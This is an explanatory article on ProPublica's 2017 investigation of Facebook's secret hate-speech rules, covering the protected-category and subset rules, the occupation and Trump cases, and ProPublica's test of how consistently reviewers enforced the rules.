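# ProPublica's 2017 investigation of Facebook's secret hate speech rules

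## What did ProPublica reveal in June 2017?

On 28 June 2017, the American non-profit newsroom ProPublica published an investigation of the internal rules Facebook used to decide what counted as hate speech. Julia Angwin of ProPublica wrote it with Hannes Grassegger, an outside contributor. They had seen the unpublished documents Facebook used to train its content reviewers, who decided whether reported posts should stay up.

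Angwin and Grassegger (2017) reported in *Facebook's secret censorship rules protect white men from hate speech* that Facebook banned attacks based on "protected categories". These included race and sex, so reviewers had to delete an attack on white men. The same attack on Black children could stay, because age was not a protected category and Facebook gave less protection to such "subsets" of a protected group. The article also covered posts about military occupation, an exemption for Donald Trump and a secret list of hate organisations. In December, ProPublica published a follow-up that tested Facebook's enforcement using posts that readers had sent in.

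### How Facebook moderated posts in 2017

In mid-2017, Facebook had nearly 2 billion users and 4,500 content reviewers. After criticism over a video of a murder, it had promised to increase the number of reviewers to 7,500. American law did not require Facebook to employ reviewers, because Section 230, a provision of a 1996 federal law, gives most internet companies immunity for what their users post. ProPublica explained that companies hired reviewers anyway because bullying and abuse could drive users away.

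Most moderation began when a user reported a post. The report joined a queue, and a reviewer kept the post or removed it. SZ-Magazin's *Stuck in the web of evil*, an investigation of reviewers in Berlin who worked for Facebook through the contractor Arvato, reported that they took about eight seconds on average to make a decision. Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of global policy management, said users were then reporting more than a million posts a day. In the two months before the June article, Facebook deleted about 66,000 hate speech posts a week.

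Facebook usually did not tell users which rule they had broken, and they could appeal only if they had lost a whole profile, page or group. Bickert told ProPublica that the company had begun to explore appeals for single posts. Facebook's public Community Standards gave general rules but not the detailed instructions. A former Arvato employee told SZ-Magazin that the exact rules were kept secret because people who knew them would find it easier to get round them.

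Facebook also wanted one set of rules for the whole world. It could hide a post in a single country, as it did when France asked it to hide a photo taken after the 2015 attack on the Bataclan concert hall in Paris. But it avoided local rules where it could, because friends on Facebook talk across borders, and when a post is hidden in one country, some of them can't see part of the conversation.

### From one page to 15,000 words

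Facebook began in 2004 as a network for college students. Chris Kelly, its first general counsel, told ProPublica that the company debated Holocaust denial internally early on and decided to allow it, while keeping its ban on bias against groups, including antisemitism. In 2008, when Facebook was already expanding abroad, its rulebook was still a single page. It listed things to remove, such as nudity and images of Hitler, and ended with an instruction to take down "anything else that makes you feel uncomfortable".

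Dave Willner joined the content team that year and reviewed about 15,000 photos a day. He found the page of rules too loose, so he and some colleagues developed a philosophy to underpin the rules while refining them. Willner became head of the content policy team, and by the time he left in 2013 the rulebook had reached 15,000 words. It was still the basis for many of Facebook's standards in 2017.

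Jud Hoffman, Willner's boss in those years, described the principles behind the rules. The team started from Facebook's mission of making the world "more open and connected", and Hoffman took openness to imply a bias towards letting people post what they want. The team drew the limits from the English philosopher John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which holds that society may exercise power over a person against his will only to prevent harm to others. It then developed a "credible threat" standard, under which reviewers removed posts describing specific actions that could threaten someone but left up threats that nobody was likely to carry out. Hoffman said that physical harm later came to seem too narrow a test, and the team began to look at how "free expression societies" dealt with the problem.

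Willner told ProPublica that with many millions of decisions a day, Facebook's approach had to be more utilitarian than a court's, and that it was "fundamentally not rights-oriented". On that view, the designers expected unjust results in some individual cases.

### What earlier leaks had shown

Outsiders had already seen parts of the rulebook. In February 2012 the website Gawker published "Abuse Standards 6.1", a manual that an aggrieved freelancer had leaked from oDesk, a site through which Facebook outsourced some of its reviewing. Social Media Collective's *The dirty job of keeping Facebook clean* (2012) highlighted a group of prohibitions headed "international compliance". Most concerned Turkey and covered maps of Kurdistan, burning Turkish flags and any support for the PKK, the Kurdish separatist party. The digital-rights group EFF described wide ridicule of the manual for banning female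 nipples while permitting crushed heads "so long as no insides are showing".

The second leak matters more for judging ProPublica's story because it had already made much of the category scheme public. In December 2016 the magazine of the Munich newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung obtained a large part of the current rules, which by then numbered in the hundreds. Krause and Grassegger's *Facebook's secret rules of deletion* (2016) presented excerpts with explanations. The technology site Digital Trends listed the protected categories from the German report and noted that migrants were only "quasi-protected", so a reviewer would leave up "migrants are dirty" but delete "migrants are dirt". *Faceblock*, from the Russian state broadcaster RT, reproduced the formula "Protected category + attack = hate speech" and cited "Tall girls are just freaks!" as a permitted post.

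An attentive reader could have guessed from that last example that adding an unprotected trait to a protected one removed the protection. The coverage was inconsistent about age. Digital Trends reported extra protection for the young and the old, while RT speculated that "kill all retirees" might have stayed up.

In May 2017, the Guardian drew on more than 100 internal manuals, spreadsheets and flowcharts for a series called the Facebook Files. Its main story, which The Irish Times also ran as *Facebook's secret rulebook on sex, terrorism and violence*, dealt mostly with threats, gore and nudity. Under the credible-threat standard it described, reviewers were to delete "Someone shoot Trump", because he was a head of state, but could leave "fuck off and die". A commentary from the research institute Data & Society treated the files as a strong argument for moderating in the open.

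### What the June article added

Facebook's protected categories were already known when ProPublica published. Its clear explanation of how Facebook treated combined traits was new to most readers, as were its American examples, especially a quiz slide on which "white men" was the right answer. Fortune (2017) noted that Facebook had illustrated "white men" with a photo of the Backstreet Boys. Angwin and Grassegger also reported the rule on occupation, a written policy to compare with Trump's post, and the recollections of people who had created the rulebook.

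ProPublica redrew the training slides instead of printing the originals, "presumably out of caution", as Gizmodo put it, so readers have to trust that the copies are accurate. Facebook cautioned that the exact wording might have changed slightly in more recent versions, which comes close to confirming that the documents were real. When Gizmodo asked about them, the company pointed only to a blog post on hate speech it had published the day before the article.

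Grassegger's website lists a Gerald Loeb Award for Beat Reporting, an American prize for business journalism, under ProPublica's *Facebook's Secret Censorship Rules Protect White Men From Hate Speech* (2017). Beat awards usually go to several stories on one subject, so the judges may have honoured a series that included the article, though the listing doesn't make this clear.

### The rule on resisting occupation

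One rule in the documents banned posts that praised "violence to resist occupation of an internationally recognized state". Facebook told ProPublica the rule was no longer in effect. Willner said the company had not wanted to decide "who is a freedom fighter". A person familiar with the rules said Facebook had since revised its definition of terrorism to include non-governmental organisations that carry out premeditated violence for political, religious or ideological ends.

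The rule affected the two sides unequally, although Willner's reason for it sounds neutral. It banned praise for one side's violence, and ProPublica reported no matching ban on praise for the occupying army.

The article connected the rule with lost posts and accounts in four disputed territories:

- **Palestine.** In 2016 Facebook blocked several editors at two West Bank outlets, Quds News Network and Sheebab News Agency, then apologised and restored their accounts after a couple of days. In early 2017 it did the same with the account of Fatah, the ruling party of the Palestinian Authority.
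- **Kashmir.** During India's crackdown on protesters in 2016, members of the Kashmir Solidarity Network found all their accounts blocked on the same day. One of them, the anthropologist Ather Zia, got hers back after two weeks with no explanation.
- **Crimea.** Many Ukrainians met a surge of deletions and suspensions after Russia occupied the peninsula in March 2014. Facebook admitted a small number of mistakes.
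- **Western Sahara.** Equipe Media, a group of journalists in the territory, which Morocco occupies, said that Facebook had disabled its account. The group opened a new one.

These cases show that Facebook repeatedly cut off journalists and activists in occupied places, but not that the occupation rule was the cause. ProPublica wrote only that the policy "appears to have had repercussions", and it produced no notice or internal record tying a deletion to the rule in any of the four cases. Facebook's explanation for the Crimean case was that reviewers had mistaken ironic language for hate speech. Katerina Zolotareva, a Kyiv communications worker whom Facebook had blocked so often that she kept four accounts, did not believe that the company had taken sides. Facebook's quick apologies in the Palestinian cases suggest error at least as much as policy.

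### Trump's post and the unseen list

After the Paris attacks of November 2015, Donald Trump, then a candidate for president, posted a call on Facebook for a complete halt to Muslims entering the United States. The training documents forbade "calls for exclusion" aimed at a protected group, and religious affiliation was a protected category, but Facebook left the post up. The Wall Street Journal had reported in 2016 that Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, ordered an exemption for it. ProPublica added the text of the policy and two explanations from unnamed sources.

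People familiar with the decision said that Zuckerberg allowed Trump's post because it was part of the political discourse. One person close to the decision-making thought that the subset rule may also have helped, since the ban could be read as aimed at Muslim immigrants rather than at Muslims in general. These accounts are in tension, because the first implies that Zuckerberg waived a rule Trump had broken, while the second suggests that Trump may not have broken it. The second account is consistent with the documents, which show that Facebook did not protect migrants from calls for exclusion, but it comes from one person, who offered it only as a possibility.

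The documents also mentioned a list of hate organisations that Facebook banned from the site. ProPublica did not have the list, but tried to infer which groups were missing from it by looking at what was still online, such as "Alt-Reich Nation", a group with a member who had recently been charged with murdering a Black college student in Maryland. This inference is reasonable but uncertain, because a banned group can stay online if nobody enforces the ban. The list also affected ordinary posts. Facebook generally prohibited calls to send people to a concentration camp, but allowed reviewers to leave up such a call against Nazis because they were a hate group.

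### Did the rules favour "elites and governments"?

The broadest claim in ProPublica's article was that, at least in some instances, the rules "tend to favor elites and governments over grassroots activists and racial minorities". Angwin and Grassegger wrote that this served Facebook's business, which needs governments not to block it.

Some of the written rules support the claim that Facebook favoured the powerful. The occupation rule favoured whoever held the territory, and Facebook relied in part on the US State Department's list of designated organisations for its terrorism policy. The Turkish prohibitions of 2012 are older and more direct evidence. Other rules are evidence against the claim. The Irish Times reported that, in the Guardian's files, anyone with more than 100,000 followers on a social media platform counted as a public figure and had less protection than a private person.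 One of ProPublica's slides used a picture of Zuckerberg with a swastika on his sleeve as an example of what users could post. The hate speech categories also did not depend on status. Techdirt's *Facebook 'Hate Speech' Rules Protect Races And Sexes* observed that white children were as unprotected as Black children. Such a rule can still leave minorities worse off if they are attacked more often, but that is a different fault from favouring the powerful.

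The article opened by comparing two Facebook posts. Clay Higgins, a Republican congressman, called for the killing of "radicalized" Muslims, and Facebook left his post up. Didi Delgado, a Black Lives Matter activist, wrote that all white people are racist, and Facebook removed her post. According to ProPublica, Higgins's post stayed up because of the word "radicalized," not because he was a congressman.

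The June article offered little beyond inference about Facebook's motives. The best document on this question comes from the German leak. According to an internal text quoted by SZ-Magazin, Facebook's failure to remove attacks on migrants had led to bad press and then to a threat by the German government to block the site in the country. Facebook changed the rule. Government pressure did therefore affect the rules, though in this case the change protected people with very little power. Bickert said that Facebook did not always comply when a government asked it to remove a post. She said it checked whether the request came from the proper authority and whether the post really broke local law, and sometimes hid the post only in that country.

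The claim about elites is more convincing if it is about who could get a decision reversed or a rule changed. Facebook had probably deleted the famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing napalm in Vietnam thousands of times before it backed down in 2016, after Norway's leading newspaper attacked Zuckerberg on its front page. Kate Klonick, a doctoral candidate at Yale Law School who had spent two years studying moderation at technology companies, told ProPublica she feared that celebrities and world leaders had disproportionate power to "update the rules". If Zuckerberg did order Trump's exemption, it is a better example of that power than anything in the training slides.

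## How did the rules come to protect white men but not Black children?

Facebook's reviewers checked the words of a post against a list of protected traits and a list of unprotected ones, and "children" was on the unprotected list. They did not judge whether white men or Black children needed more protection. The "global hate speech algorithm" that ProPublica described was, in 2017, a set of written instructions that people followed, not software. Richard Allan wrote in *Hard Questions*, a post on the company's blog, that Facebook was "a long way from being able to rely on machine learning and AI" to assess hate speech. Digital Trends repeated one Berlin reviewer's remark that "We're expected to think like machines", which was a complaint about a different part of the rules.

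### The procedure

The instructions come down to three questions about a reported post:

1. Does it make one of the listed kinds of attack?
2. Do protected traits alone define the people it attacks?
3. Does an exception apply?

If the answers were yes, yes and no, the reviewer deleted the post.

Scarola's *You Can Read Facebook's Leaked Rules for Policing Hate Speech* lists all seven kinds of attack named in the slides: calls for violence, calls for segregation, calls for exclusion, degrading generalisations, dismissing, cursing and slurs. A bigoted post that did none of these things could stay up. The guidelines were "very literal", according to ProPublica's December follow-up, so mockery or sarcasm often stayed up when a plain insult with the same meaning would have been removed.

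For the second question, reviewers had a list of eight protected traits: race, ethnicity, national origin, religious affiliation, sex, gender identity, sexual orientation, and serious disability or disease. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2020) reproduces this list and the list of what Facebook did not protect: age, occupation, appearance, social class, political ideology, continental origin, religions and countries.

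Religion and nationality seem to be on both lists because the rules distinguished between people and the religion or country they belong to. Gizmodo's *Leaked Facebook Rules Reveal Why It Won't Protect Black Children* gave the examples "Christians are assholes", which reviewers had to delete, and "Christianity is for assholes", which they could leave. Facebook used the same distinction later in 2017 when ProPublica asked about particular posts. It defended allowing several attacks on a religion, but took down a cartoon that it said attacked the religion's members. Users could also claim that a nation was superior, but not at another nationality's expense, so the slides prohibited "The French are the best but the Irish suck!"

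The exceptions depended on who the target was and why the writer used the words. Facebook told ProPublica that standard hate speech protections did not apply to public figures, and it counted Chanelle Helm, a Black Lives Matter activist, as one. Allan wrote that people could repeat someone else's hateful language to condemn it, and could use a slur about themselves.

### Five cases

The first three groups in this table come from the quiz slide, and the last two come from the posts that open ProPublica's article.

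| Target | Protected traits | Other traits | Result of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | Race, sex | None | Delete |
| Black children | Race | Age | Leave up |
| Female drivers | Sex | Driving | Leave up |
| "Radicalized" Muslims | Religious affiliation | Being radicalised | Leave up, as Facebook did with Clay Higgins's post |
| White people | Race | None | Delete, as Facebook did with Didi Delgado's post |

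The quiz makes the rule look like a preference for white people, partly because of the groups its author chose. Tracy pointed out in *Facebook's hate speech rules allow for disturbing comments against black children* that if the choices had been Black men, male drivers and female children, the right answer would have been Black men. The Week's *Facebook teaches its censors to protect 'white men' from hate speech* reported that the rules protected "Irish women" but not "Irish teens", two groups that don't differ by race.

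Higgins wrote his post in early June 2017, after an attack in London killed seven people. The full text, which Snopes (2017) reproduced, declared that all of Christendom was at war with "Islamic horror". It said that no "radicalized Islamic suspect" should receive any quarter, and urged readers to hunt such people down and "Kill them all." On 5 June a Facebook spokesperson told Gizmodo that the post did not break the hate speech rules because it was not directed at all Muslims (*Congressman Calls for Holy War on Muslims on Facebook*).

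That reply is good evidence for the subset rule, since Facebook gave it three weeks before ProPublica published the documents. The company's position fits the written rule, because "radicalized" narrows the target by something other than religion, though Gizmodo thought the position did not hold up to scrutiny. It is less clear whether the rule was sensible for this post. Higgins's spokesperson said he meant terrorists, but his post said "suspect", which includes people who may have done nothing. Facebook also had a separate ban on credible threats, but its reply to Gizmodo dealt only with hate speech.

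Facebook removed Delgado's post saying that all white people are racist and disabled her account for seven days. Race alone defined her target, so the answer to the second question was yes. ProPublica did not report which kind of attack the reviewer had found, though "degrading generalisation" seems most likely. Delgado was arguably making a claim about how racism works rather than insulting anyone, but the procedure left little room for that argument if a reviewer read the sentence as a generalisation about a race.

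The two decisions show how little the severity of an attack mattered. Facebook deleted a post that generalised about a whole race but kept one that called for killing part of a religious group. Gizmodo's account of the slides differs, saying that Facebook still forbade calls for violence, exclusion and segregation against subsets. ProPublica's phrase "broader latitude" leaves room for such a limit. Gizmodo's example of a forbidden post, a call for the police to kill "Black Lives Matter thugs", names a narrower group, although Gizmodo described it as a call for violence against Black people. But such a ban should have covered Higgins's post, which Facebook defended, so ProPublica's reading fits that decision better.

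### Migrants

Facebook did grade attacks by severity for one group. After large numbers of Syrians began arriving in Europe, it made migrants a "quasi-protected" category. Reviewers were to delete calls for violence against migrants and dehumanising generalisations about them. Mic's *Facebook moderators are trained to protect "white men" and not "black children"* reported that users could still dismiss migrants, curse at them, and call for their exclusion or segregation.

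The rules used grammar to distinguish degrading language from dehumanising language. As with "dirty" and "dirt" in the German leak, "filthy" was acceptable and "filth" was not, because the documents banned comparisons to filth or disease only "when the comparison is in the noun form". The noun equates people with filth rather than attributing a quality to them. One slide therefore gave "Migrants are lazy and filthy" as an example of an acceptable post.

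Allan said the compromise was meant to remove threats without stifling debate over who may cross a country's borders. That is a fair reason to allow calls for exclusion, because deleting all of them would mean deleting ordinary election promises to close the border. It is a much weaker reason to allow people to curse at migrants, which Mic found "baffling".

### The kind of trait, not the size of the group

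Facebook's rules protected white men because race and sex were both on the list of protected traits. They didn't protect Black children because age was not on the list. Facebook called unprotected groups like Black children "subsets", which is confusing because white men are also a subset of white people.

Under Facebook's rule, a group lost protection if any one of its defining traits was unprotected, and some of the press coverage got this wrong. Scarola described white men as the only "broad group" on the quiz slide, but a group's size did not matter. The rule would have protected deaf Irish women, a far smaller group than Black children, because disability, national origin and sex were all on the list of protected traits. Huddleston (2017), in *Facebook's Hate Speech Rules Make 'White Men' a Protected Group*, suggested that two protected traits outweighed one, but reviewers did not compare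 the number of traits. The rule covered white people, who have one protected trait in the table, but would not have covered disabled Black children, who have two, because age was unprotected.

Because "child" and "adult" both refer to age, the veto, read literally, meant that a user could attack all Black people in two posts, one about Black children and one about Black adults, and both could stay up. A single post attacking Black people would come down. The same applied to other groups, such as white people or Muslims. Anyone who understood the rule could also easily get around it by adding a word such as "drivers" to the name of the group they wanted to insult.

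### What the opposite rule would have done

Facebook could have protected any group with at least one protected trait, instead of requiring that every trait be protected. ProPublica did not report that the company ever considered this.

Under the opposite rule, race would have been enough to protect Black children whatever their age, and sex would have been enough to protect female drivers. Facebook would have had to remove Higgins's post because it targeted people partly by religious affiliation. But the rule would also have protected groups that people have good reason to attack. Catholic priests who abuse children would have been protected because of their religion, and male rapists because of their sex. Facebook might also have had to remove complaints about Irish bankers or Russian generals, many of which are ordinary political speech.

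A compromise would be to ignore added traits such as age and occupation but let a description of someone's conduct remove protection. This would allow the post about abusive priests and still protect Black children. But reviewers would have to judge whether the description was sincere. "Radicalized" may refer to people who support violence, or it may disguise an attack on Muslims, and a reviewer with a few seconds and no knowledge of the writer has little evidence to tell which.

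Adding age to the protected list, as Facebook later did, is simpler. It protects Black children but leaves female drivers unprotected, because a single unprotected trait still removes a group's protection. Without some further qualification, it would also make "teenagers are lazy" an attack on a protected group.

### Why Facebook chose this design

ProPublica's explanation of the subset rule comes from one unnamed person familiar with the decision, who said that some subgroups, such as "female drivers," had not seemed especially sensitive and that the default was to allow speech. This explanation is plausible. If the designers were thinking of jokes about female drivers, they may not have realized that they were also deciding what people could say about Black children.

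Whoever wrote the quiz, however, knew about this result, because the slide listed Black children alongside white men and taught reviewers that only the white men were protected. Tracy asked Facebook why it did not protect children as a category and had received no reply when the Daily Dot published the story. Huddleston wrote that some traits were left unprotected because they were considered less central to a person's identity, but gave no source for this. That reasoning would fit occupation much better than age.

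Caroline Sinders, an online harassment researcher at the Wikimedia Foundation, also disputed the judgement about female drivers. In VentureBeat's *Facebook's hate speech rules ignore justice by chasing equality* (2017), she called the lack of protection for them "a hyper-specific example of upholding misogynist thought". Her point has force because insults about female drivers usually rely on a belief about women, so the unprotected word "drivers" narrows the target without changing what the insult is about.

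The volume of decisions and the wish for a single worldwide standard shaped the whole rulebook that Willner's team had built. A spokesperson told ProPublica in December that guidelines written for consistent use across regions and cultures were sometimes "blunter" than the company would like. Both pressures are reasons to have reviewers check words against a list rather than assess a group's history, but not to let one unprotected trait cancel a group's protection. A reviewer in any country can look for a protected trait as quickly as for an unprotected one. Of the reasons on record, only the preference for leaving speech up helps to explain why Facebook chose the narrower rule.

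### The dispute over colour-blindness

Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Maryland, told ProPublica that the rules adopted an idea of "color-blindness" that conflicted with the purpose of equal protection. She said they would protect "the people who least need it" and take protection away from those who really need it. ProPublica contrasted Facebook's rules, which defended all races and genders equally, with American law, which at the time permitted some preferences for women and racial minorities to redress discrimination.

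Monika Bickert replied for Facebook that the policies "do not always lead to perfect outcomes". She called this the reality of having rules for a global community whose members disagree about what is acceptable to share.

Citron and Bickert were to some extent talking about different things, because the quiz slide is open to two complaints. One is that the rules were race-blind and treated an attack on white people like an attack on Black people. The other is that a group lost protection when it was defined partly by an unprotected trait. Facebook could have fixed either problem without fixing the other. If it had kept the rules race-blind but stopped unprotected traits from removing protection, both Black and white children would have been protected. If it had favoured disadvantaged races but still let unprotected traits remove protection, the rules would have allowed attacks on both white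 men and Black children.

Citron was criticising race-blind rules in her remark about colour-blindness. Her charge that Facebook took protection away from people who needed it is also true of Black children, but in their case the veto was responsible. In the remarks ProPublica printed, she did not explain who would decide which groups need more protection in each country, or what a reviewer should do when a post crosses between countries with different histories. Techdirt, looking at the difficulty from Facebook's side, pointed out that in much of the world white men are neither numerous nor historically powerful. Sinders went further than Citron and said that Black children should have more protection than white men, because the children are more marginalised and already face more attacks. She, too, would have needed a way to rank groups outside the United States.

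Bickert's answer defends race-blindness reasonably well but hardly defends the veto. The need for consistency justifies having one rule, but not this particular rule. Facebook's own practice also weakens the appeal to global uniformity. Allan described how the company had studied the word "kalar" in Myanmar, which has harmless uses, and decided to remove it when people used it as a slur. After the conflict in Ukraine began in 2014, Facebook also started to remove the slang names that Russians and Ukrainians had long used for each other. Local history could therefore change which words counted as attacks. Facebook had even created a new category of people with partial protection in response to the arrival of refugees in Europe, so it was able to make a special rule for a vulnerable group.

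Bickert was still reluctant to rank groups after the 2017 controversy. A 2019 article in Vanity Fair, which Butterflies and Wheels' *A much-debated topic in Menlo Park* quotes at length, described a meeting about the phrase "men are scum". Internal research had found that attacks on women upset users more than attacks on men did. One proposal was to protect women from all hate speech and men only from explicit calls for violence. Bickert said her instinct was "not to treat the genders differently", and worried about having a policy that applied to "everybody—except for men". The argument was about whether to treat men and women alike, as the rules already treated races alike. Because it involved no unprotected trait, abolishing the subset rule after ProPublica's story would not have settled it.

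### What Facebook told the public

Allan published his post on 27 June 2017, the day before ProPublica's article. He defined hate speech as anything that "directly attacks people based on what are known as their 'protected characteristics'", and listed much the same traits as the slides, with gender as a separate item. He disclosed the guideline on migrants but did not mention subsets, and he admitted that Facebook too often got decisions wrong.

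The omission matters because anyone who had read only Allan's post would have expected Facebook to remove an insult to Black children for being Black. In plain English, such an insult is an attack based on race. The definition that Tracy quoted, which referred to attacks on "any protected category of people", did not mention the veto either. Bickert's interview shows that Facebook knew ProPublica was working on the subject, though there is no evidence that the company timed the post to get ahead of the story. A user who reported an attack on Black children that summer and was told that it broke no rules could not tell whether the reviewer had made a mistake or followed the instructions.

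## Did reviewers apply the rules consistently?

Reviewers often made different decisions about similar posts, and in December 2017 Facebook admitted a number of mistakes after ProPublica asked it to explain 49 cases. Monika Bickert of Facebook had told ProPublica for its June article that the company audited every reviewer's work each week to check that they applied the rules consistently. But the article gave no results from those audits and described two posts about racism that Facebook had removed although they seemed to break no rule.

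In about 2015, Stacey Patton, a journalism professor at Morgan State University in Baltimore, wrote a post asking why it was not a crime when "White freelance vigilantes" and agents of the state killed unarmed Black people. Facebook removed the post immediately and disabled her account for three days without telling her why. The removal is hard to explain under the written rules. Patton was asking a question, and even if a reviewer took it as an attack, the phrase "freelance vigilantes" should have limited its target to a subset of White people, which the rules did not protect.

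The other post was by Leslie Mac, a co-founder of Safety Pin Box, whose subscribers gave money to support Black liberation. She told "white folks" that their silence when racism happened in public was violence. This was a closer call, because race alone defined the people she was addressing. Facebook apologised and restored her account after the technology site TechCrunch wrote about it. Saxena reported in *Safety Pin Box founder locked out of Facebook* that the lockout lasted about seven hours. The actor Matt McGorry had shared Mac's post, and Saxena thought that some of his followers had probably reported it to Facebook.

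Mac told ProPublica that all her Black women friends who wrote about race had been banned at some point. Mary Canty Merrill ran an informal test of whether the author's race made a difference, according to EURweb, which cited USA Today. After Facebook removed her post beginning "Dear white people" and suspended her account, Merrill had white friends post the same text and got other people to report it. Most of the copies stayed up, and Facebook suspended none of the friends. The result suggests bias against Black authors, but ordinary disagreement between reviewers could also explain it.

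### How ProPublica tested enforcement

ProPublica began collecting cases in August 2017, after the white supremacist rally in Charlottesville, Virginia. Its *Have You Experienced Hate Speech on Facebook?* invited readers to send in posts through an automated chat program on Facebook Messenger. People who preferred not to use Facebook, or whom it had blocked, could fill out a survey instead. The reporters wanted examples "regardless of the outcome", though people who were happy with a decision had little reason to write in.

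The invitation opened with a post insulting Heather Heyer, who had died in an attack on protesters in Charlottesville. The post did not break the hate speech rules, which protected groups and not individuals. Facebook eventually deleted it because it broke the rules on bullying and because it came from the Daily Stormer, which was on the secret list of hate organisations. A reviewer who checked the post only against the hate speech rules would have been right to leave it up.

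ProPublica published the results in late December in *Facebook's Uneven Enforcement of Hate Speech Rules*, by Ariana Tobin, Madeleine Varner and Julia Angwin. Readers had sent in more than 900 posts, and the reporters asked Facebook to explain its decisions on 49 of them. Most came from people who thought Facebook had wrongly left hate speech up, and a few from people who thought it had removed legitimate posts. The article doesn't explain how the reporters chose the 49.

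Facebook said its reviewers had made a mistake in 22 cases, and it defended their decisions in 19. In six others, it said the content broke the rules but no reviewer had properly judged it, because users had not reported it correctly or the author had deleted it. It did not have enough information to respond about the remaining two.

### Similar posts, different decisions

Facebook treated two similar anti-Muslim posts differently. A reader, Holly West, reported an image with the words "the only good Muslim is a fucking dead one", and Facebook told her in an automated message that it did not break the Community Standards. Yet Facebook removed a comment that read "Death to the Muslims" after users had reported it repeatedly. Both posts broke the rules, and Facebook took down the image when ProPublica asked about it. The reviewer was at fault for leaving the image up, because religious affiliation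 was a protected trait, nothing limited the target to a subset of Muslims, and the message did not depend on sarcasm or local knowledge.

Annie Ramsey, a feminist activist, had founded a group called "Double Standards" whose members worked together to report offensive posts about women. They complained repeatedly about a picture of a woman in a shopping cart, as if she were goods for sale. Facebook left it up, saying there was not enough context to show non-consensual sexual touching. It removed a second picture of a woman in a shopping cart, which had a caption about returning a "defective sandwich-maker" to Wal-Mart. The woman in that picture was covered in blood, and Facebook banned images that mocked the victims of sexual assault or serious injury.

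The final decisions were therefore consistent with the rules, and any objection to the first picture is an objection to the rules, which had no clear ban on presenting a woman as merchandise. However, Facebook did prohibit dehumanisation, and in its reply to ProPublica it discussed only sexual touching. The second picture also showed a problem with enforcement, because Facebook removed it only after the group had reported it many times.

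Angie Johnson reported a racist joke to Facebook. It was a photo of a Black man with a missing tooth and a Kentucky Fried Chicken bucket on his head, with a caption in mock dialect about spending food stamp money on watermelon and fried chicken. Facebook said the image could stay because it contained no specific attack on a protected group. Another reader, exasperated by racial inequality, wrote "White people are the fucking most", and Facebook soon removed her comment.

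In the first decision, the reviewer correctly followed a flawed rule, which required an explicit attack and so missed a plain racist stereotype. The second decision is harder to judge. Cursing at a protected group was a listed attack, but the comment doesn't clearly insult anyone, and a reviewer may have reacted to the swear word. In ProPublica's list of all 49 cases, this comment appears to be one of the two on which Facebook said it lacked the information to respond.

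Annie Ramsey reposted a suggestive picture of a sleeping woman and a string of comments calling for rape, with a caption saying that women don't make such memes or comments. Facebook banned her from posting for 30 days. It restored the post after ProPublica asked about it, and a spokesperson said the caption condemned sexual violence. The rules already allowed people to repeat hateful material to condemn it, so this was another reviewer's mistake. Facebook had no process for Ramsey to appeal it.

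Facebook had made the same kind of mistake before. Allan described how in 2016 it removed a post in which the activist Shaun King had shared hate mail sent to him. Allan said reviewers often found intent hard to judge because they didn't know a post's social context, but Ramsey had stated her intent in the caption.

### Facebook's reply

Justin Osofsky, Facebook's vice president for global operations, apologised for the mistakes and wrote, "We must do better." He wrote in *The Ongoing Battle to Fight Hate* that 28 of the 49 items broke the rules and that Facebook had removed any that were still on the site. He said that another 19 complied with the rules and that Facebook stood by its decision to keep them up. Facebook could not locate the other two.

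His totals match ProPublica's, since 22 mistakes and six unreviewed violations make 28. But his description of them does not fit the answers that Facebook had given case by case. Counting the entries in ProPublica's list gives this result:

| Facebook's answer | Left up | Removed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer made a mistake | 17 | 4 | 21 |
| No reviewer properly judged it | 7 | 0 | 7 |
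| The decision was right | 14 | 5 | 19 |
| Not enough information | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **All cases** | **38** | **11** | **49** |

The list has 21 mistakes and seven unreviewed items, while the article has 22 and six, so the reporters probably counted one borderline case differently. Osofsky's statement differs more. Four of the 28 posts he counted as violations broke no rule, and Facebook had removed them by mistake. Facebook had also taken down five of the 19 posts that he said it had rightly kept up, including "Men really are trash", which it called a "gender-based attack", and one that used the slur "cracker". According to Facebook's answers, 29 items broke the rules and 18 did not. Osofsky's totals are close to these only because his two errors almost cancel out.

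The difference matters because his summary left out the users Facebook had wrongly silenced, though he acknowledged in general terms that the company made mistakes in both directions.

The 14 posts that Facebook defended leaving up are better evidence about the rules than about the reviewers. Five, by Facebook's account, attacked a religion or ideology rather than its followers, and three were about public figures. Facebook found no explicit attack on a protected group in another five, although it said one of these should have carried a warning for graphic content. The remaining post was the first shopping-cart picture.

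Osofsky also repeated the figure of about 66,000 deletions a week, which Allan had published in June. The figure was rough. According to Allan's notes, it included posts that users had reported as hate speech but Facebook had deleted for another reason, as well as posts deleted by mistake. It left out hate speech that users had reported under another heading, and anything Facebook removed by deleting a whole page, group or profile. The figure gives some idea of the scale of the work, but it doesn't measure how accurately reviewers applied the rules.

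Osofsky promised to double the safety and security team to 20,000 people in 2018, including staff who were not reviewers. Facebook (2018) reported that by December the team had about 30,000 people, about 15,000 of them reviewers. That was twice the 7,500 reviewers it had when ProPublica published its investigation.

Osofsky said Facebook could not rely on AI for hate speech as much as it did for nudity, because hate speech often depended on context, such as whether people were using a slur about themselves. Software could flag the most blatant language but could not yet account for context. This was a good reason not to let software decide a case like Ramsey's, but it doesn't explain why a person approved the image West reported, which was blatant enough for software to have flagged.

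Facebook came to depend much more on software. The share of removed hate speech that Facebook found before any user reported it rose from 23.6% at the end of 2017 to about 95% by 2020, according to the company's *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020). Those percentages don't measure whether the decisions were right. Machines now make most moderation decisions, according to *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, a paper from the Oversight Board, the independent body that examines Meta's moderation.

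### Why 22 out of 49 is not an error rate

Some of the press treated the figures as an error rate. Business Standard's *Facebook apologises for being inconsistent about offensive posts* (2017), citing The Telegraph, reported that moderators had failed to make the right decision "almost half the time". Engadget's *Facebook apologizes for its moderation 'mistakes'* (2017) gave the figures without calculating a rate.

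The sample came mostly from people who believed Facebook had made a mistake, and the reporters then picked 49 cases out of more than 900. Such a sample would contain many errors even if reviewers were usually right. At a million reports a day, a 1% error rate would mean 10,000 mistakes daily, more than enough for ProPublica's readers to find examples. The findings are equally consistent with a much higher error rate.

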